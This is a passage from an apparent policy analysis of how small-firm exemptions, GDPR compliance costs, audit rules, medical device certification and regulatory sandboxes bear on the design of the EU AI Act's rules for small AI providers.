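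Weak enforcement could explain why some effects faded. By April 2022, European authorities had imposed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion, about 14% of which came from a single fine on WhatsApp. Few small firms were ever inspected. Websites may have dropped suppliers in May 2018 out of fear and taken them back a few months later, when no enforcement had followed. In that case, the recovery would reflect reduced pressure and would not be evidence that small suppliers had learned to comply. Stricter enforcement might have kept them out for longer. The lasting effect in advertising, which regulators scrutinized most, fits this explanation.

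Some of the products that disappeared may have been bad ones. Among apps on sale just before the GDPR took effect, 29.7% of those that asked for sensitive information, such as a phone's location or contacts, left within a quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. Apps that left had also received fewer updates beforehand. Among new apps, weighted by use, the share that asked for sensitive information fell from 57% to 47%, although part of that decline had begun before the law.

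This explains some of the exit, perhaps much of it. But only about 4% or 5% of all apps left in a normal quarter, so even those that asked for nothing sensitive left at three to four times the usual rate. The GDPR seems to have driven out intrusive apps along with many harmless ones that weren't worth the trouble of checking. None of the main studies estimates the value of the privacy people gained, so they can't show whether it outweighed the losses.

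### The GDPR's own relief for small firms

The GDPR has one real exemption based on size. Article 30 requires organisations to keep a written record of how they use personal data, including what they hold, why they hold it and who receives it. Under Article 30(5), organisations with fewer than 250 staff are exempt unless the use is likely to put people at risk, is more than occasional, or involves sensitive data such as health records.

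Those conditions exempt very little processing. Every employer runs a payroll, which means using employee data regularly rather than occasionally. In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities confirmed that a small organisation had to include this regular use in its record, but could leave out any processing that met all three conditions. A firm with a one-off project, such as a single prize draw, might shorten its record by half a page. Figures on how many firms rely on the exception are hard to find, but most would have gained little from it.

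The reform of 2025 and 2026 makes the exception much wider. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) suggested raising the limit to 750 staff and requiring records only for uses likely to put people at high risk. Parliament's committees wanted the small mid-cap class to include firms with up to 1,000 staff, according to the European Parliament's *Simplified rules for small “mid-cap” companies*. The final text sets the limit for records at fewer than 1,000 staff.

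The same text, published by the Council of the EU, drops the condition about occasional use. It requires records in any event when a firm's core business obliges it to appoint a data protection officer, for instance because it monitors people on a large scale. A firm that has one high-risk activity needs to record only that activity. For the eight-person dental practice, the change would look roughly like this:

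| Use of personal data | Record under the old rule | Record under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payroll | Yes, because it is regular | Probably not |
| Patients' health records | Yes, because they are sensitive | Probably not, if the practice is too small to count as large-scale |
| Ranking job applicants with AI | Yes | Probably yes, as a likely high risk |

The new limit for the record-keeping exemption is based only on staff numbers. A company with 900 employees and €5 billion in revenue would qualify, although its revenue is too high for a small mid-cap. The financial ceilings apply only to softer provisions, such as the duty to consider small mid-caps' needs in codes of conduct.

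Parliament adopted the regulation on 24 November 2026 by 572 votes to 44, with 42 abstentions, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese*. The Council must still formally approve it, and it will enter into force 20 days after publication. Until then, the limit of 250 applies.

The savings will probably be small, because a firm must still review its uses of data to find out which are high-risk, and that review is much of the work of making the record. It must also still obey the rest of the GDPR. The Commission now expects the whole package, which also changes many other laws, to save businesses €380 million a year. První zprávy's *Evropská unie chce omezit byrokracii. Úlevy mají získat i větší podniky* (2026) rightly points out that this is an estimate, not savings already made.

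The old exception did so little that researchers could learn almost nothing by comparing firms with 240 staff to firms with 260. The GDPR provides evidence of how uniform duties affect small firms, but very little evidence of whether exempt firms would have caused more harm. Australia, which exempts most small businesses from its privacy law, is a better source of evidence on that question.

### What carries over to AI rules

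The GDPR covers almost every firm, because almost every firm has customers or employees, whereas the AI Act's high-risk duties cover only selected uses. A start-up that makes photo-editing software must comply with the GDPR but will never need a conformity assessment. The high-risk rules should therefore have a smaller average effect on start-ups than the GDPR did, even if they have a larger effect on the firms they cover. If a third of AI start-ups had high-risk products and lost 30% of their funding deals, and the rest lost none, the average loss across all AI start-ups would be 10%.

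Investors and customers are likely to react to AI law much as they did to the GDPR. Investors who don't know what a law will cost may stay away before any costs arise, and foreign investors may do so first. Employers could behave as websites did in 2018. A personnel manager worried about an unfamiliar law may buy hiring software from the best-known provider, even if the eight-person start-up has done all its paperwork. Relief for the start-up would not prevent this, because the problem is what its customers believe. Recognised standards might help more, because a small provider could show customers that it meets them.

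Some of the GDPR's effects have no close equivalent in AI law. Many apps and websites lost advertising income because users refused consent, but the AI Act doesn't require companies to get each applicant's consent before using a hiring product. Unlike the GDPR, the Act also lowers most maximum fines for SMEs.

The two laws also treat existing products differently. The GDPR applied to every app in the store on the same day, so developers had to fix old apps or remove them. The AI Act's high-risk rules will not apply to most systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly, so a sudden wave of withdrawals in December 2027 is unlikely. If the rules do harm small providers, the first sign should be products that never launch, which are much harder to count than withdrawals.

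The AI Act will also be harder to study than the GDPR. Its duties take effect in stages, and lawmakers have already changed the dates once. American states are passing their own AI laws, so the US is a less clean comparison than it was in 2018. AI products are changing so fast that two groups of firms may not stay comparable for long.

Because the AI Act's high-risk rules cover only some uses, researchers can make a comparison inside Europe that the GDPR hardly allowed. They could follow start-ups that sell hiring software and ones that sell, say, scheduling software, in both Europe and the US, from now until well after December 2027. If funding and launches fell only for European hiring software, the AI Act would be the most likely cause. To do this properly, researchers would need to start collecting the figures before the rules apply.

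## What small-firm exemptions did in other fields

The GDPR shows how small firms fare under a law that covers almost everyone, but evidence on the effects of exempting them has to come from fields where exemptions have existed for years. American finance has the best evidence, because some listed companies are exempt from an audit that very similar companies must pay for. Australia's privacy law has one of the broadest exemptions anywhere, but there is little data on its effects. European medical device makers have no general exemption, but they have worked for years under a system of outside assessment much like the AI Act's.

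### Audits of small listed companies

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires managers of every listed company to assess its internal controls each year. These are the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments. Larger companies must also have an outside auditor test the controls and give an opinion.

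Companies with less than $75 million in public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) have never needed that opinion. Regulators kept postponing the duty for them until Congress made the exemption permanent in 2010. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the office that audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two later exemptions. Since 2012, most newly listed companies with revenue below a limit, now $1.235 billion, have been exempt for up to five years. In 2020, regulators also exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue and a public float below $700 million.

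An exempt company must still have its accounts audited and avoids only the outside check on the procedures that produced them. It resembles the hiring start-up, which must meet the AI Act's requirements but judges for itself whether it does.

In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of these companies told investors that their internal controls worked when they probably didn't, and didn't fix the weaknesses. The resulting loss in operating performance was an estimated $719 million. Share prices also took longer to reflect the problems, which delayed an estimated $935 million fall in market value.

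Adding the last two figures would overstate the harm, because when a share price falls late, investors who sell before the fall gain much of what the buyers lose. The fairest comparison is probably $388 million saved against $719 million lost, though even that is less certain than it looks.

One reason is that auditors also miss ineffective controls. Freewritings' *Section 404(b) Auditor Attestation* (2018), a law blog's summary of the study, reports that about 9.3% of the exempt companies claiming effective controls had ineffective ones. The audit would have lowered that rate to 5.8%, preventing a little over a third of the false reports. If the $719 million covers every suspected misreporter, the audit would have saved only about $270 million of it, less than the fees. If it covers only the misreporting caused by the exemption, as the summary suggests, the exemption cost nearly twice what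 it saved in fees.

The $388 million also leaves out consultants and companies' own staff time. One biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would raise its audit fees by $500,000 and its internal costs by another $400,000. If exempt companies typically saved almost as much on internal costs as on fees, the two sides would be about equal.

The savings went to the shareholders of every exempt company, while the losses fell on shareholders of the few that misreported. This roughly fits the idea of an unsafe long tail, since most exempt firms did no damage but a minority may have done enough to outweigh the savings. Shareholders can protect themselves somewhat by checking whether a company is exempt and paying less for its shares, or by spreading their money over many companies, but job applicants ranked by an exempt start-up's software don't have these options.

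### What the audit costs

Congress created the exemption because small companies complained about the cost, and the early evidence supported them. *The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below the $75 million line. These companies should be alike in most ways, so a sudden difference between them probably comes from the law. The blog Sequence Inc. quotes figures from what appears to be an early version of the study, in which the average annual audit fee was $370,700 without the new duties and $882,300 with them.

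Later estimates are much lower.

| Estimate | Companies | Rise in annual audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| Iliev, early version | Near the $75 million line, in the law's first years | $511,600 |
| Ge and colleagues | Worth less than $300 million, 2007–2014 | $73,165 |
| GAO | 98 that lost their exemption, 2019–2023 | $219,000 (median) |

The estimates cover different companies, and Iliev's includes the cost of the managers' own assessment as well as the auditor's opinion. But the rules also became cheaper to follow. In 2007 regulators adopted a new auditing standard that dropped procedures they considered unnecessary. An exemption based on first-year costs may therefore be more generous than later costs justify. The same could happen with AI rules if lawmakers set thresholds before firms and assessors have learned to do the work efficiently.

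Iliev also found that complying with the rules led companies to report their earnings more cautiously, as Congress intended, but on balance lowered small companies' market value. The investors the law was supposed to protect apparently thought the protection cost more than it was worth, at least in those first years.

The SEC, the US securities regulator, estimates that fewer than 6% of exempt companies paid for the auditor's opinion voluntarily in 2024. This is weaker evidence that the audit is poor value, because managers with something to hide would refuse it even if it was good value for their shareholders. Companies also have no reason to count the benefits to anyone else, such as greater public confidence in the stock market.

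### No visible decline after 2020

Small listed companies do not always have worse records than larger ones. GAO reproduces SEC figures on how often companies had to correct material errors in their published accounts between 2014 and 2016.

| Type of company | Auditor's opinion on controls required? | Average share correcting accounts each year |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | No | 2.5% |
| Mid-sized | Yes | 2.7% |
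| Largest | Yes | 1.5% |
| Newly listed, under the 2012 exemption | No | 4.0% |

The smallest companies corrected their accounts about as often as the mid-sized ones, even though only the mid-sized ones needed the extra audit. That could mean the audit adds little, or that exempt companies make more errors and nobody finds them. The newly listed companies did worst, but many are young and growing quickly, and might have made as many mistakes even with an auditor checking their controls.

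The 2020 exemption allows a better test, because it freed companies that the rule had covered. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers* (McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, 2024) compared them with companies that stayed under the rule. According to the SEC's summary, most newly exempt companies stopped getting the auditor's opinion, but they showed no significant difference in the weaknesses their managers disclosed or in the quality of their accounts.

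This is the best evidence in finance that an exemption can be harmless, and it contradicts the earlier estimate. Both studies may be right about the companies they cover. The companies exempted in 2020 had already built and tested their controls, which would probably take years to weaken. Auditors had also become used to considering controls in an ordinary audit. The SEC warns that both the costs and the benefits of the extra opinion may now be smaller than in the period most researchers studied.

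For AI, the result is more reassuring about relaxing rules for established providers than about exempting new ones from the start. A company that has already built a good testing process is likely to keep much of it, but a start-up that has always been exempt may never have built one.

### How the exemption grew

In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting another 1,596 companies from the auditor's opinion, about 60% of those that still need it. A company would need the opinion only if it had a float of at least $2 billion and had been reporting to the SEC for at least five years. Only 19% of companies would remain fully regulated, but they account for 93.5% of the total float.

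The second figure is a fair reason to be less alarmed by the first, because investors' losses depend on how much money is at stake. The equivalent for AI would be the share of users or affected people whom fully regulated providers serve. Lawmakers rarely have that number when they set a threshold by headcount.

Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that many of the newly exempt companies are not small. GE Vernova, an energy company with about 75,000 employees and a float of $144 billion, would qualify because it has been reporting for less than five years since it separated from General Electric. Georgiev supports simplifying the categories but argues that an exemption meant to ease new companies in would become the permanent norm.

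In the proposal, the SEC argues that larger companies generally have stronger controls and more analysts watching them, so the audit finds less. It admits that these controls may be strong partly because auditors have been checking them. It also expects lower costs to encourage more companies to go public, but the evidence for that is thin. *Regulatory Costs of Being Public* (Ewens, Xiao and Xu, 2024) estimates that disclosure and governance rules cost the median listed company 4.1% of its market value, but that rising regulatory costs explain only a small part of the fall in the number of listed companies.

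### Companies that stop at the line

In the first years after 2003, some American companies stayed below the $75 million threshold and kept their exemption by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. They also published more bad news, which tends to keep a share price down.

The effect seems to have been small and temporary. *Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* (Dharmapala, 2022) compared the number of companies just under the line with the number a smooth distribution would predict. It found no excess before the law, a modest one from 2003 to 2009, and almost none from 2010 to 2015. Dharmapala concludes that this casts some doubt on claims that the rules are very burdensome. However, companies can't control their share price precisely, so some may have tried to stay below the line and failed.

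Headcount is much easier to control. In France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees, firms cluster just below that number. Garicano and colleagues used this clustering, in data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007, to estimate that the cost of the extra duties is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. For a firm with 50 employees earning €40,000 each, that would be €46,000 a year.

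In a 2013 version of the study, Garicano and colleagues found that small firms gain and workers bear most of the burden, even though workers have no say in whether a firm hires its fiftieth employee. Firms above the threshold hire fewer people because each one costs more, which pushes wages down. Small firms then pay lower wages without having to carry out the duties.

The French economy loses less than 1% of GDP if wages adjust freely, but more than 5% if wages can't fall and some people lose their jobs instead. Both estimates come from an economic model, so the size of the loss is much less certain than the existence of the cluster of firms at 49 employees. Some firms may also have reported 49 employees while using contractors for the rest of the work, in which case they grew more than the official figures show.

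The researchers did not measure whether employees of firms with 49 staff were harmed by having fewer legal protections, so the French evidence covers entrenchment but not the harm that many small, exempt firms might do. The main lesson for AI laws is that a duty starting at a fixed headcount can distort firms' growth even when compliance costs only a few per cent of payroll.

### Deaths at small workplaces

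Workplace safety offers a direct measure of harm. In the United States, Congress has long barred the federal safety agency, OSHA, from making routine safety inspections of employers with ten or fewer staff in low-hazard industries. Small workplaces are the most dangerous, as critics of the exemption usually point out, but the danger doesn't come from small firms in the way they suggest.

In *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk*, Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006) compared deaths per 100,000 workers from 1992 to 2001 by the size of the workplace and, separately, by the size of the firm that runs it. The smallest workplaces had the highest death rates, and among firms of any given size, larger workplaces were safer. But among small workplaces, those run by small firms were safer than many others.

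The most dangerous workplaces were sites with fewer than 20 workers run by firms with 20 to 999 employees. Their death rates were two to five times those at similar sites run by smaller or larger firms, according to Insurance Journal (2006). The Los Angeles Times' *Safety Seen in Small Numbers* gives the example of a restaurant chain with three branches of 15 employees each, which would tend to be less safe than a single restaurant with 45. Nelson told the paper that when a small business adds locations, the complexity of managing them can distract from safety. Large firms can afford safety specialists, and the owner of a single restaurant probably sees most of what happens there.

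The research organisation RAND (2006) suggested that the record of small single-site firms might justify lighter regulation, and that OSHA should pay more attention to mid-sized firms with small sites. By this reasoning, an inspection exemption for firms with ten employees is fairly well targeted, while one for firms with up to 250 or 750 would include many of the worst workplaces. The EU has moved towards the broader kind of exemption by extending AI Act relief to small mid-caps.

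The study compares firms of different sizes, not inspected firms with uninspected ones, so it can't show how many people would die if OSHA exempted the safer group from inspections. Mendeloff and colleagues also found that the higher death rates in small businesses were related to violations of OSHA's rules, which suggests better compliance would save lives there.

The owner of a small workshop also often works beside the employees and faces the same machines, which gives the owner a reason to be careful that the founder of a small AI company lacks. The founder of the hiring start-up will never apply for a job through her own software and may not meet anyone it has wrongly rejected. A firm's small size may therefore protect people less in AI than it did in these workplaces.

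The researchers counted deaths because, according to RAND's summary, they believed that smaller firms were especially likely to under-report injuries. Deaths are hard to hide, but AI has no equally reliable measure of harm. A biased rejection usually leaves no trace that an outsider could count, and reports of minor incidents will probably miss small firms, as injury reports did.

### Australia's privacy exemption

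Australia's Privacy Act generally exempts businesses with annual turnover of up to A$3 million from its main rules on collecting, using and protecting personal information. Some kinds of business, including health services such as dental practices, must comply whatever their size. A start-up with A$2 million in turnover may be exempt even if it holds records on three million job applicants.

In February 2023, the government's review of the Act proposed ending the exemption. The reviewers argued that small businesses now hold far more personal data than they did when Parliament created the exemption in 2000, so a low turnover no longer implies a low risk. They also noted that comparable countries have no such exemption, which makes it harder for Australia to persuade the EU that data sent there is safe. Small-business groups replied that many of their members had no staff to handle privacy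 law and could not easily afford to comply. The review partly accepted this, and recommended that the government study the effects on small businesses and prepare support for them before ending the exemption.

In September 2023, the Australian government agreed in principle to end the Privacy Act's exemption for small businesses. Capital Brief's *Small businesses no longer exempt under planned Privacy Act overhaul* reported that the change would affect 2.3 million companies, which would get time to prepare. But Parliament's first set of reforms, in 2024, left the exemption alone. A draft bill for the second set followed on 31 August 2026. Gadens' *Tranche 2 privacy reforms* (2026) counts about 40 proposals in the package and describes the bill as potentially the biggest overhaul of the country's privacy rules since 2014. Sparke Helmore's *A new era for privacy in Australia* lists ending the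 exemption among several recommendations that the government had agreed to but left out of the bill.

None of this shows whether the exemption has caused harm. Exempt businesses generally don't have to report data breaches to the regulator, so the official breach figures leave out most of them. The review's case therefore relies on an inference from how much data small businesses hold. Small businesses base their case on compliance costs, which most of them have never had to pay.

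Without waiting for the law to change, researchers could get better evidence by testing the security of a random sample of businesses with turnover just under and just over A$3 million, or by tracing identity fraud cases back to the business that lost the data. If the two groups protected data equally well, ending the exemption would probably bring little benefit. Equal protection could also be a sign that the law is weakly enforced against the businesses it covers.

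Australia's experience also makes it doubtful that lawmakers can exempt small AI firms now and remove the exemption later if it proves to be a mistake. Ending Australia's exemption would give 2.3 million companies a new duty at once, while the people whose data would be better protected might never notice. The American audit exemption has been even harder to reverse, and each major change since 2010 has widened it.

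### Medical devices and the queue for certificates

The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices is the closest match to the AI Act's conformity assessment, which has the same basic design. Device makers must keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and, for all but the lowest-risk products, usually get a certificate from a notified body. Small makers get a few concessions but no exemption from certification, so the regulation shows how outside assessment affects an industry of small firms.

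According to the European Commission, about 90% of Europe's more than 38,000 medical technology companies are SMEs, most with fewer than 50 employees.

The EU's medical device regulation has applied since May 2021, and a companion law on diagnostic tests since May 2022, but neither is yet fully in effect. Product Compliance Institute's *Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics* (2025) attributes the delay to a combination of stricter requirements for devices already on sale, notified bodies that couldn't handle the work, and many manufacturers that weren't ready. Hospitals risked running short of devices as makers withdrew them. Lawmakers extended the deadlines through three amending regulations, and the last deadline is now in 2029, twelve years after the laws were passed.

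Open Legal Blog Archive's *Medical devices* (2026) reports that an official evaluation found the rules had caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks and delayed patients' access to devices. It is harder to establish whether small makers suffered more than large ones, because figures on certificates, fees and withdrawals rarely separate them. SMEs are so numerous that they would make up about 90% of the companies withdrawing products even if size made no difference. To show a disproportionate effect, researchers would need to compare withdrawal rates for small and large makers of similar devices.

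Waiting for a certificate probably hurts start-ups more than large manufacturers. A large manufacturer still has income from its other products, while a start-up with a single product has none until the certificate arrives. If the start-up spends €50,000 a month, a year's wait costs it €600,000, perhaps several times the assessment fee, so a fee discount would barely help. The cost models for the AI Act mostly leave out such delays.

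The extensions also helped existing products more than new ones. A maker with a certificate under the old rules could, on certain conditions, keep selling its device while it waited for a new one. A newcomer had no old certificate and needed a new one before its first sale. Regulators had good reason to grant the extensions, since removing thousands of working devices from hospitals would have hurt patients. But the extensions gave established makers an advantage unrelated to safety. The AI Act will do much the same for systems already on sale when its high-risk rules start to apply.

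In December 2025 the Commission proposed broadly revising both laws, which it expects will save €3.3 billion a year, according to EU Reporter's *EU moves to fix failing medical and in vitro device rules* (2025). Most of the relief would go to makers of every size. Certificates now last at most five years. Under the proposal they would generally have no expiry date, though notified bodies would still review them periodically and could set a time limit for good reason, according to a UK government memorandum. This would shorten the queue by removing many routine renewals.

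Small firms would get a little extra. Every manufacturer needs access to a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance. Larger firms must employ one, while smaller firms may use an outsider, who currently has to be "permanently and continuously" at their disposal. The proposal would drop those words, making it easier for small firms to share an expert. The European Parliament says the Commission could also charge SMEs less for some services, such as scientific advice, but that wouldn't reduce what notified bodies charge for certificates.

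The EESC's *Proposal for a Regulation*, an opinion from the committee that represents employers, unions and other groups in EU lawmaking, says higher notified body fees must not undo the simplification. It also calls for stronger monitoring of medical devices after sale to offset more flexible checks beforehand. This is reasonable if hospitals and makers report problems reliably, but small makers may have too few devices in use to notice a rare fault quickly. A defect that affects one patient in 10,000 would appear about ten times a year in a device used on 100,000 patients a year, but about once every ten years in one used on 1,000 a year.

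Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU, so the present rules will stay in force for some time. A start-up that makes diagnostic software will probably have to wait in the queue for a certificate, and from August 2028 its notified body will also have to check that the software meets the AI Act's requirements.

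## What studies of sandboxes have found

A few months of a regulator's attention might help a start-up waiting for a certificate or an investor more than a lower fee would. The best evidence on whether sandboxes help in this way comes from the one that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has run for financial technology firms since 2016. Its participants raised money more often than similar firms, but economists disagree about whether the sandbox was the reason. AI sandboxes are newer and smaller, and have so far produced more guidance than data.

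### Money raised by firms in the UK sandbox

A financial start-up usually needs the FCA's permission before it can serve customers. In the sandbox it gets a restricted authorisation, a case officer to guide it, and about six months to test its product on a limited number of people. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) examined the first five groups of participants, 118 firms that entered between November 2016 and April 2019. Its sample was the 56 firms left after excluding large companies such as HSBC and firms with incomplete records.

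One study compared firms that had already entered a regulatory sandbox with firms that would enter later. It also matched 54 sandbox firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry and location.

| Change after entering the sandbox | Compared with later entrants | Compared with firms that never entered |
|---|---|---|
| Capital raised | +15.0% | +15.1% |
| Chance of raising capital in a given quarter | +3.1 percentage points | +3.3 percentage points |

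In an average quarter, a firm had a 6.1% chance of raising any money, so three extra percentage points is an increase of about half. The effect appeared in the first quarter after a firm entered the sandbox, peaked in the third and faded after about two years.

The 15% figure is inexact. Cornelli and colleagues added 1 to every amount so that they could take logarithms, and because firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, the resulting percentage depends partly on the unit of money. They report similar results with other methods, but the finding that sandbox firms were more likely to raise any money at all is easier to interpret. The final version of the study, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also finds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to patent inventions.

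Supporters of AI sandboxes sometimes quote a much bigger number. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) reports that firms that successfully completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. That figure leaves out participants whose tests failed, and the peers may have been weaker companies to begin with. The overview also credits the sandbox with cutting the average time to authorisation by 40%, but the FCA had already chosen firms with well-developed plans, which might have been authorised faster anyway.

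### Selection or endorsement

The FCA admits firms that offer a genuine innovation, have a proper test plan and need its help. If it chooses well, the firms it admits might have raised more money than others even without the sandbox. Investors might also treat admission as an endorsement, or the case officer's advice might make a firm a better investment.

Cornelli and colleagues favour the last two explanations. The increase was largest for small and young firms, which investors find hardest to judge. After entering a sandbox, firms attracted more first-time investors and a larger share of foreign investors, who would know least about them. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less advice.

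Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) reached a different conclusion in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*. They paired each sandbox firm with a high-growth start-up founded in the same industry and year, giving 46 pairs for comparing company accounts and 38 for comparing fundraising.

| Average | Similar firms outside | Sandbox firms before entry | Sandbox firms after entry |
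|---|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which the firm raised capital | 12.8% | 19.6% | 16.2% |
| Employees | 10.6 | 18.9 | 25.3 |

Sandbox firms were larger and raised money more often than the firms they were paired with, but both differences existed before they entered the sandbox. The researchers found no statistically significant improvement in fundraising or size afterwards. They conclude that the sandbox mostly screened for better companies.

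That finding is weaker than it sounds because the study covered so few firms. The study estimates the change in the chance of raising capital at about −1 percentage point, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. The first study's increase of 3 points is within that range. The same increase expressed as a proportion, one half, is not, because these firms raised money more often to begin with, and half of 19.6% is almost 10 points. The studies therefore conflict only if the sandbox raises every firm's chances by the same proportion. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that differences between the statistical models explain some of the disagreement.

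Both studies also have a timing problem. Founders probably apply to the sandbox when their product is almost ready, which is also when they would look for investors, so funding could jump just after entry even if the sandbox had no effect. Comparing early entrants with later ones doesn't rule this out, because the later entrants' products may not have been ready yet.

Selection very likely explains part of the gap between participants and outsiders. The quick, short-lived rise in funding after entry looks more like the effect of an endorsement than of real improvement, since a firm that had become better should keep its advantage for longer than two years. The results on survival and patents, however, suggest that firms did improve. Comparing participants with firms that the FCA only narrowly rejected would help to show how much of the gap is due to selection, because those firms were also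 ready to apply.

A sandbox's endorsement may be worth less under the AI Act than in the FCA's scheme. Firms in the FCA's sandbox need a licence, and taking part brings them closer to getting one. The eight-person start-up that sells hiring software doesn't need a licence, and a sandbox can't certify its product.

### Effects on competitors and customers

Hellmann and colleagues found that a sandbox helped, rather than harmed, its participants' small competitors. They counted new high-growth start-ups in 23 industries from 2015 to 2020, leaving out those in the sandbox. When a firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups than usual appeared in its industry two to three quarters later. After four quarters, more companies in the industry were raising money.

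Imitation might explain this. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in the UK agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Founders of later platforms then knew the regulator would probably accept this method. If AI sandboxes also settle questions publicly, they could lower the cost of entry for firms that never take part.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The increase was statistically clear in only some of the quarters tested, and an industry about to grow quickly could have attracted both sandbox applicants and other founders.

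Neither study measures harm to consumers. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to evaluate the effects on consumers or financial stability. Hellmann and colleagues look only at company size, fundraising and entry. A firm can raise money, survive and file patents while selling a product that hurts people, so we can learn very little from these results about the long tail of small firms with unsafe products. Researchers could get closer to measuring harm by comparing complaints and compensation per customer at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox.

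The FCA's *What we're learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026) reports that 37% of applications to those services involved AI in 2026, up from 31% in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the proposed products had a retail element, so mistakes could affect ordinary customers. For 92% of the firms, it was their first time using the services, which is a good sign for newcomers, although a first-time user can be a large company.

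### Spain's AI sandbox

Spain opened the first sandbox under the AI Act. Its authorities accepted applications from late December 2024 to 30 January 2025, and testing began on 3 April. They chose 12 projects from 44 applications, as Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, reports. All 12 involved high-risk systems, including:

- a tool for rating borrowers' credit
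- a system that transcribes emergency communications
- facial recognition and digital age checks
- an early warning system for incidents in crowds
- a telephone system that monitors patients

Another participant's product checks job applications against the requirements of a post, much like the hiring start-up's. Spain chose a variety of systems to learn about many sectors. This makes good use of the few places in a sandbox, but a second hiring product would probably have had a poor chance of being admitted, however badly its makers needed advice.

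The main documented result is a set of guidelines on complying with the Act, which Spain's AI agency, AESIA, published in December 2025, drawing on the sandbox. Any firm can use them, including the 32 unsuccessful applicants. The lists of selected projects describe the systems but give little information about company size, so the share of small firms is hard to establish. Nobody seems to have compared how the 12 participants and the rejected applicants fared afterwards.

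The sandbox was also expensive for its size. In 2022, Spain planned to spend €4.3 million on the pilot over about three years. That is roughly €358,000 for each of the 12 projects, although the money also had to cover the guidance and setting up the scheme.

### Data protection, medical and Utah sandboxes

Data protection authorities started their sandboxes earlier. The UK's regulator received 64 applications for its first round in 2019 and admitted ten, for a trial that lasted just over a year. Small companies were a minority of the participants, which also included organisations such as Heathrow Airport and the drug company Novartis. The Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe* describes how Norway's authority set up its sandbox in 2020 under the country's AI strategy. The authority received 25 applications for its first round and took four projects, two of them from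 start-ups. Neither regulator charged a fee, so the cost to participants was mostly staff time.

These sandboxes gave advice without suspending the law, which makes them a close precedent for the EU's design. In one Norwegian project, the national welfare agency wanted to predict which people on sick leave would need further help. The project's exit report concluded that the agency's legal basis for training the model on past cases was uncertain. This answer was disappointing but useful, because the agency learned it before putting the system into use and other public bodies could read the reasoning. A study of fundraising would not measure that kind of benefit.

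The UK's medical regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock for AI used as a medical device. Its pilot, which ended in spring 2025 after about a year, included five technologies, one of them from the multinational Philips. The pilot explored how to detect errors in AI-generated text and how to monitor products after sale. In November 2026 the MHRA announced a further round on how to evaluate the safety of digital mental health products (*AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). The lessons are as much for the regulator as for the firms, and they don't yet show whether participants reached the market sooner or with safer devices.

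Utah pairs its regulatory mitigation agreements with a research programme, the Learning Lab, according to a survey of AI sandboxes by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The first agreement, in 2024, gave ElizaChat, a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers, 30 days to correct a violation before the state would impose a penalty. The state's AI office studied mental health chatbots at the same time, and the scheme helped to produce a 2025 Utah law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what they do with users' data. The acne prescription pilot could provide better evidence on harm, because physicians check what the system prescribes.

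| Sandbox | Applications | Admitted | Share admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK data protection, first round | 64 | 10 | 16% |
| Norway data protection, first round | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| Spain, AI Act pilot | 44 | 12 | 27% |

### The count of EU sandboxes

In mid-2025, Ahern found that Spain was the only EU country with an AI Act sandbox in operation. Croatia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were preparing theirs, and Czechia, Hungary, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had said they intended to set one up. Another 16 had published no detailed plans. Her count covers 26 of the 27 EU countries because it omits Greece.

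The latest count, in The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), is that only one of the 27 EU member states had a working sandbox in May 2026. Others may have opened one since.

The total also depends on what counts as a sandbox. Ahern counts only those set up for the AI Act, which excludes the one run by Denmark's data protection authority, even though it covers AI. The Future of Life Institute described Denmark's sandbox as already operational in May 2025. A firm with a question about personal data might find the Danish sandbox just as useful as one set up for the Act.

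Several other countries have been running trial sandboxes. German authorities simulated one from May 2025 with two medical AI products and published their final report in March 2026. The results include a document that sets out what the AI Act requires of such products. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, predicts in *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026) that exit reports may significantly speed up conformity assessment, but two simulated cases are not enough to confirm this. An EU-funded project, EUSAiR, offered further pilots between October 2025 and June 2026, with room for up to 90 products from companies of any size.

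### Staff time and weak incentives

Taking part in a sandbox takes work even when it is free. CIPL advises participants to set aside enough money, staff and technical resources, and to appoint people with legal and technical skills. If one person at the eight-person start-up spent half her time on the sandbox for six months, the firm would give up about 6% of its labour over that period, compared with 0.06% at a company of 800. Critics cited by The Regulatory Review doubt that small firms have the expertise to apply.

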